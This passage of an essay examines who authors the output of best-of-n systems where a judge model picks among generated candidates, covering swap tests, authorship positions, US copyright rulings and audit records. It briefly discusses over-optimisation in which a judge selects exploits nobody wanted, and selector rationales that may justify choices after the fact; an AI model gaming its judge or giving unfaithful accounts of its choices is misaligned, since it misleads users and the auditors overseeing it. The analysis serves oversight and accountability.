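| Generator's probabilities | about 6,400 |
| Random draws | at least 396 |
| Judge's choice among 16 | at most 4 |

Random sampling therefore determines about 100 times as much of the text as the judge does, though many of the random draws only select between wordings that mean the same thing.

The judge contributes little to the selected answer even when it chooses often. In Bhandari and colleagues' runs with K2-Horizon as generator, Kimi-K3 as selector and four candidates per turn, the generator wrote 196,000 tokens per attempt and the selector wrote about 67,000. The selector affected the run only through its picks, one for each of about 41 turns. Each pick carries at most two bits, for a total of at most 82 bits per attempt.

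Counting bits gives them all equal weight, but a single bit can determine what matters most to the user. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the generator says yes in half of its answers. All but about one in 33,000 pools of 16 candidates contain both a yes and a no, so the judge nearly always determines which the user reads. If the generator says yes in 99% of its answers, only 15% of pools contain a no. In the other 85%, every candidate says yes, so the generator has already determined the answer.

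### Swapping the judge and swapping the generator

A swap test measures how far the output depends on each model. Researchers test the judge by having a second judge choose among the same candidates. They test the generator by having the original judge choose from a new pool written by a second generator. New candidates can change the result even when they come from the same generator, so researchers also need a baseline in which the original generator writes a new pool and the original judge chooses from it.

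In an invented example with four candidates, the first generator says yes to the medicine question half the time and the second says yes 90% of the time. The first judge always prefers a yes and the second always prefers a no. Starting from the first generator and the first judge, the three tests give these results:

| What changes | What stays the same | How often the wording changes | How often yes or no changes |
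|---|---|---|---|
| Only the candidates | Generator and judge | Almost always | 12% |
| Judge | Candidates | At least 88% | 88% |
| Generator, and so the candidates | Judge | Almost always | 6% |

The verdict depends mostly on the judge, although the wording depends on the generator. Swapping the generator changes the verdict even less often than drawing fresh candidates does, because the second generator almost always supplies the yes that the first judge favors. But this result depends on which judge is in place, and under the second judge the same swap would change the verdict 64% of the time. The test therefore measures a model's influence in a particular system, not a fixed share of the authorship.

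Bhandari and colleagues nearly ran this test by combining two generators with two selectors, but they did not hold the candidates fixed, since each pick led the agent into a new state with new candidates. With four candidates per turn, replacing the generator Qwen3.6 with K2-Horizon raised the pass rate by 25 points, averaged over the selectors. Kang and colleagues kept the generator, replaced a weak judge with a strong one, and saw a rise of 17 points.

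A swap test can miss an effect that both selectors share. In Bhandari and colleagues' runs with four candidates, swapping either the generator or the selector changed the average number of turns by less than one, even though both selectors cut the average from 65 to 70 turns to about 41. A swap test should therefore include random picking as one of the judges.

### Whose purposes the choice serves

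The third criterion traces the judge's preferences to people, starting, for an LLM judge, with whoever wrote its instructions. Bhandari and colleagues told their selectors to prefer "concrete, verifiable actions over vague ones" and to penalize actions that had already failed. With Qwen3.6 as the generator, the selectors picked looping commands less often than random picking would have, which fits the second instruction. They also picked longer commands, although nothing in the instructions was about length. That preference may be a side effect of looking for progress, or it may come from the selectors' training.

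To help separate these explanations, one could delete an instruction and have the judge choose again from the same candidates. If the judge still avoided loops without being told to, there would be less reason to credit that preference to the prompt's writer.

A reward model's preferences come partly from the labellers and the people who wrote their instructions. The model can also inherit values from its base model that neither group chose. Whoever set n, the number of candidates sampled, decided how strongly all these preferences would count, perhaps while thinking only about how much computation it would take.

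Purposes may explain some features of an answer and not others. If labellers generally liked full, well-organised explanations, their preference helps explain why the judge chose B for its polish. It doesn't follow that any of them wanted users to believe air magnifies the Moon.

### Four positions on authorship

The simplest argument for authorship favors the generator, because it wrote the text. The factor-n limit also means that no judge can make an answer more than n times as likely as the generator made it. When the generator nearly always gives the same answer, replacing the judge rarely changes the result. But the generator also wrote the losing candidates, so its probabilities explain how a user could get either A or B without explaining why the user got B.

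Supporters of the view that the judge is the author can argue that the judge explains why B appeared and not A, because once the generator had written both, only the judge treated them differently. Their case is stronger when there are more candidates or when the system selects at every turn. If developers have already trained the generator on the judge's picks, some of what looks like the generator's contribution is also the judge's. But recognising a good answer can be much easier than producing one. A judge might correctly rank a proof first without being able to write any of it, and it would be odd to call that judge the proof's author.

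There is a case for treating developers as the author, since they chose both models, collected the comparisons or wrote the rubric, and set the number of candidates. Unlike the models, they can also be held responsible for harm. Their claim is strong for features they asked for and tested, such as a preference for cautious medical advice, but weaker for preferences they didn't know the judge had. In ordinary use, they also see neither the question nor the candidates. Labellers have a smaller claim than developers, since each supplied only some of the thousands of comparisons.

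The last position is that the answer has no single author, because "why this answer?" can mean several things. The generator accounts for the answer being fluent English about medicines, and chance accounts for much of its exact wording. If the generator was likely to produce both yes and no answers, the judge's selection accounts for the verdict. The designers' choices account for the standard the judge applied and the number of candidates it compared.

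This position fits the swap test best, since the wording and the verdict in the example depended on different models. But it can become an excuse if everyone involved blames someone else. Asking about one feature of the answer at a time avoids this. If half of the generator's samples are yes and 94% of the system's final answers are yes, selection accounts for the extra 44 percentage points, and the next step is to find out where the judge's preference for yes came from.

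### Answers that nobody prefers

As n grows, over-optimisation can make the output depend more on the judge while reflecting less of what people wanted from it. In the earlier example of rare exploits, best-of-1,000 returned an exploit 63% of the time. A swap test would attribute those answers to the judge, because a judge without the flaw would have picked others. Yet perhaps no labeller preferred them, and the developers would have rejected them on sight.

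Developers can look for such cases by training a second judge on the same comparisons from a different random start, as Coste and colleagues did to build their ensembles. If the two judges pick different answers from the same pool, the choice depended partly on chance in training. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the two judges may share a flaw.

Even if nobody wanted the selected answer, the person who decided to search 1,000 candidates can be responsible for it, because that person could first have had experts read the answers that the judge ranked highest.

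### When a person does the selecting

Some writers do the judge's job themselves, using a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. A program shows several continuations of a passage, the writer keeps one, and the model continues from there. Repeating this can produce a whole essay or story in which the model wrote nearly every word. A writer who picks one of eight continuations 200 times supplies at most 600 bits of information, a small part of what the text contains.

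By the information criterion, this writer is no more an author than a learned judge that makes the same number of choices. They differ in purpose and control. The writer can steer towards an idea that no single branch contains and change the plan after reading something unexpected. A writer who dislikes every branch can ask for more or edit one by hand, while best-of-n must return a candidate even if all of them are bad. Readers can also ask the writer why a passage is there.

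A human selector, like a learned judge, enforces only the standard they apply. A writer who picks branches for their ideas and style may keep an invented quotation without noticing, much as the judge in the Moon example kept a false explanation.

### Copyright in a selected output

Copyright law has a developed position on whether choosing something makes a person its author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, published in January 2025, considers the theory of authorship by adoption, under which a person becomes the author of something unplanned by deciding to keep it. The theory goes back to a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings. The court suggested that bad eyesight or a clap of thunder might cause a copyist to produce a variation by accident, and that the copyist could then adopt it and claim copyright.

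Commenters on the Office's inquiry disagreed about whether this covers AI. An association of Christian publishers compared a user who keeps prompting until the output fits to a painter who keeps dabbing at the canvas. The Authors Guild compared the same user to someone who keeps spinning a roulette wheel until they like the result. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, argued that if he went to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and found one, that would not make him its author.

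The Office sides with the critics. It argues that a user who revises a prompt and tries again is "re-rolling" the dice, and gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over any of them. It also endorses a comment from the Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts that the "selection of a single output is not itself a creative act". Best-of-n closely resembles this kind of choice, except that a model makes it instead of the user.

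The Office treats the selection and arrangement of several outputs differently. It found that copyright protected the applicant's selection and arrangement of AI-generated images alongside human-written text in the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the images themselves. A writer who picks each passage of a long text seems to fall between the two cases.

The Office's reasoning also weakens the claim to authorship of someone who only writes a judge's rubric. The Office relies on court decisions holding that a client who commissions a work and gives the artist detailed suggestions has contributed ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. But it says that future systems might give users enough control over the output to justify a different conclusion.

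According to Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a machine cannot be an author. Because Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the only author of an image and claimed no creative contribution of his own, the court did not decide how much human direction would be enough to make a person the author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

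*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises the question that Thaler's case left open. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, then refined it in Photoshop. *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026) explains that Allen compares the system to a camera. The Copyright Office replies that the system determined what the picture looked like and that Allen's effort does not make him its author. It adds that he could have registered his later edits alone. *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026) reports that both sides have asked the court to decide without a trial. The case is still pending. Another suit, which Mondaq dates to May 2026, concerns a photograph that an AI program redrew in the style of van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

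Who can own a text under copyright is a separate question from who caused it to appear. US copyright law requires a human author, so neither the generator nor the judge can qualify, however much each shaped the output. A person who picks an output may have no copyright in it and still be responsible for the result. If a manager has a model write 16 letters to a tenant and sends the only threatening one, the tenant receives a threat because of the manager's choice, even though the manager didn't write the letter.

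### Records that would show who decided

Copyright registration runs more or less on the honor system, according to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*, because it is hard to prove that an image came from AI. The Copyright Office registered a comic book before learning that AI had generated its images. Selection inside an AI system is even harder to detect from outside, because the returned text looks the same whether it was chosen from 16 candidates or was the only draft. An outsider would need records that the developers made at the time.

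| Record | What an outsider could establish |
|---|---|
| All n candidates, in the order the judge saw them | Whether the generator had also written a different answer |
| Scores or verdicts, and the rule for ties | Whether the judge separated the candidates or chance did |
| The exact version of the judge, with its prompt or rubric | Whether it makes the same choice again, and what another judge would choose |
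| The exact version of the generator, with the user's prompt and the temperature | How often the generator gives this answer without selection |
| n, the selection rule and who approved them | How much the judge's preferences counted, and on whose authority |
| Training comparisons and labelling instructions | Whether a preference matches what labellers chose or what their instructions asked for |

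An investigator looking into a disputed answer would first read the rejected candidates. If they all made the same claim as the selected answer, the judge did not decide that claim. If they differed, the investigator could rerun the judge, then repeat the selection at random and with a different judge. The judge's version matters because developers replace judges, as Nie and colleagues did, and a later version might rank the same candidates differently. For an agent, the system would have to store the candidates and the history at every turn.

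A judge's own explanation is weaker evidence. Bhandari and colleagues required their selectors to return the number of the chosen candidate, followed by a rationale of one or two sentences. Because the rationale comes after the number, it may justify a choice the selector had already made. An investigator could test the rationale by editing the candidates. For example, if the rationale is that an action runs the tests, the investigator can remove the tests from that action and see whether the selector still picks it.

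Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Sixteen candidates of 400 tokens come to about 26 kilobytes of plain text, so the pools for a million answers would take about 26 gigabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern, because rejected candidates can repeat personal details from the user's question. They can also contain harmful advice. Developers could limit these risks by keeping complete records for only a random sample of answers and giving only approved auditors access. A sample is enough to measure what a judge generally favors, but to investigate a complaint about a particular answer, an auditor needs the pool from which the judge chose it.
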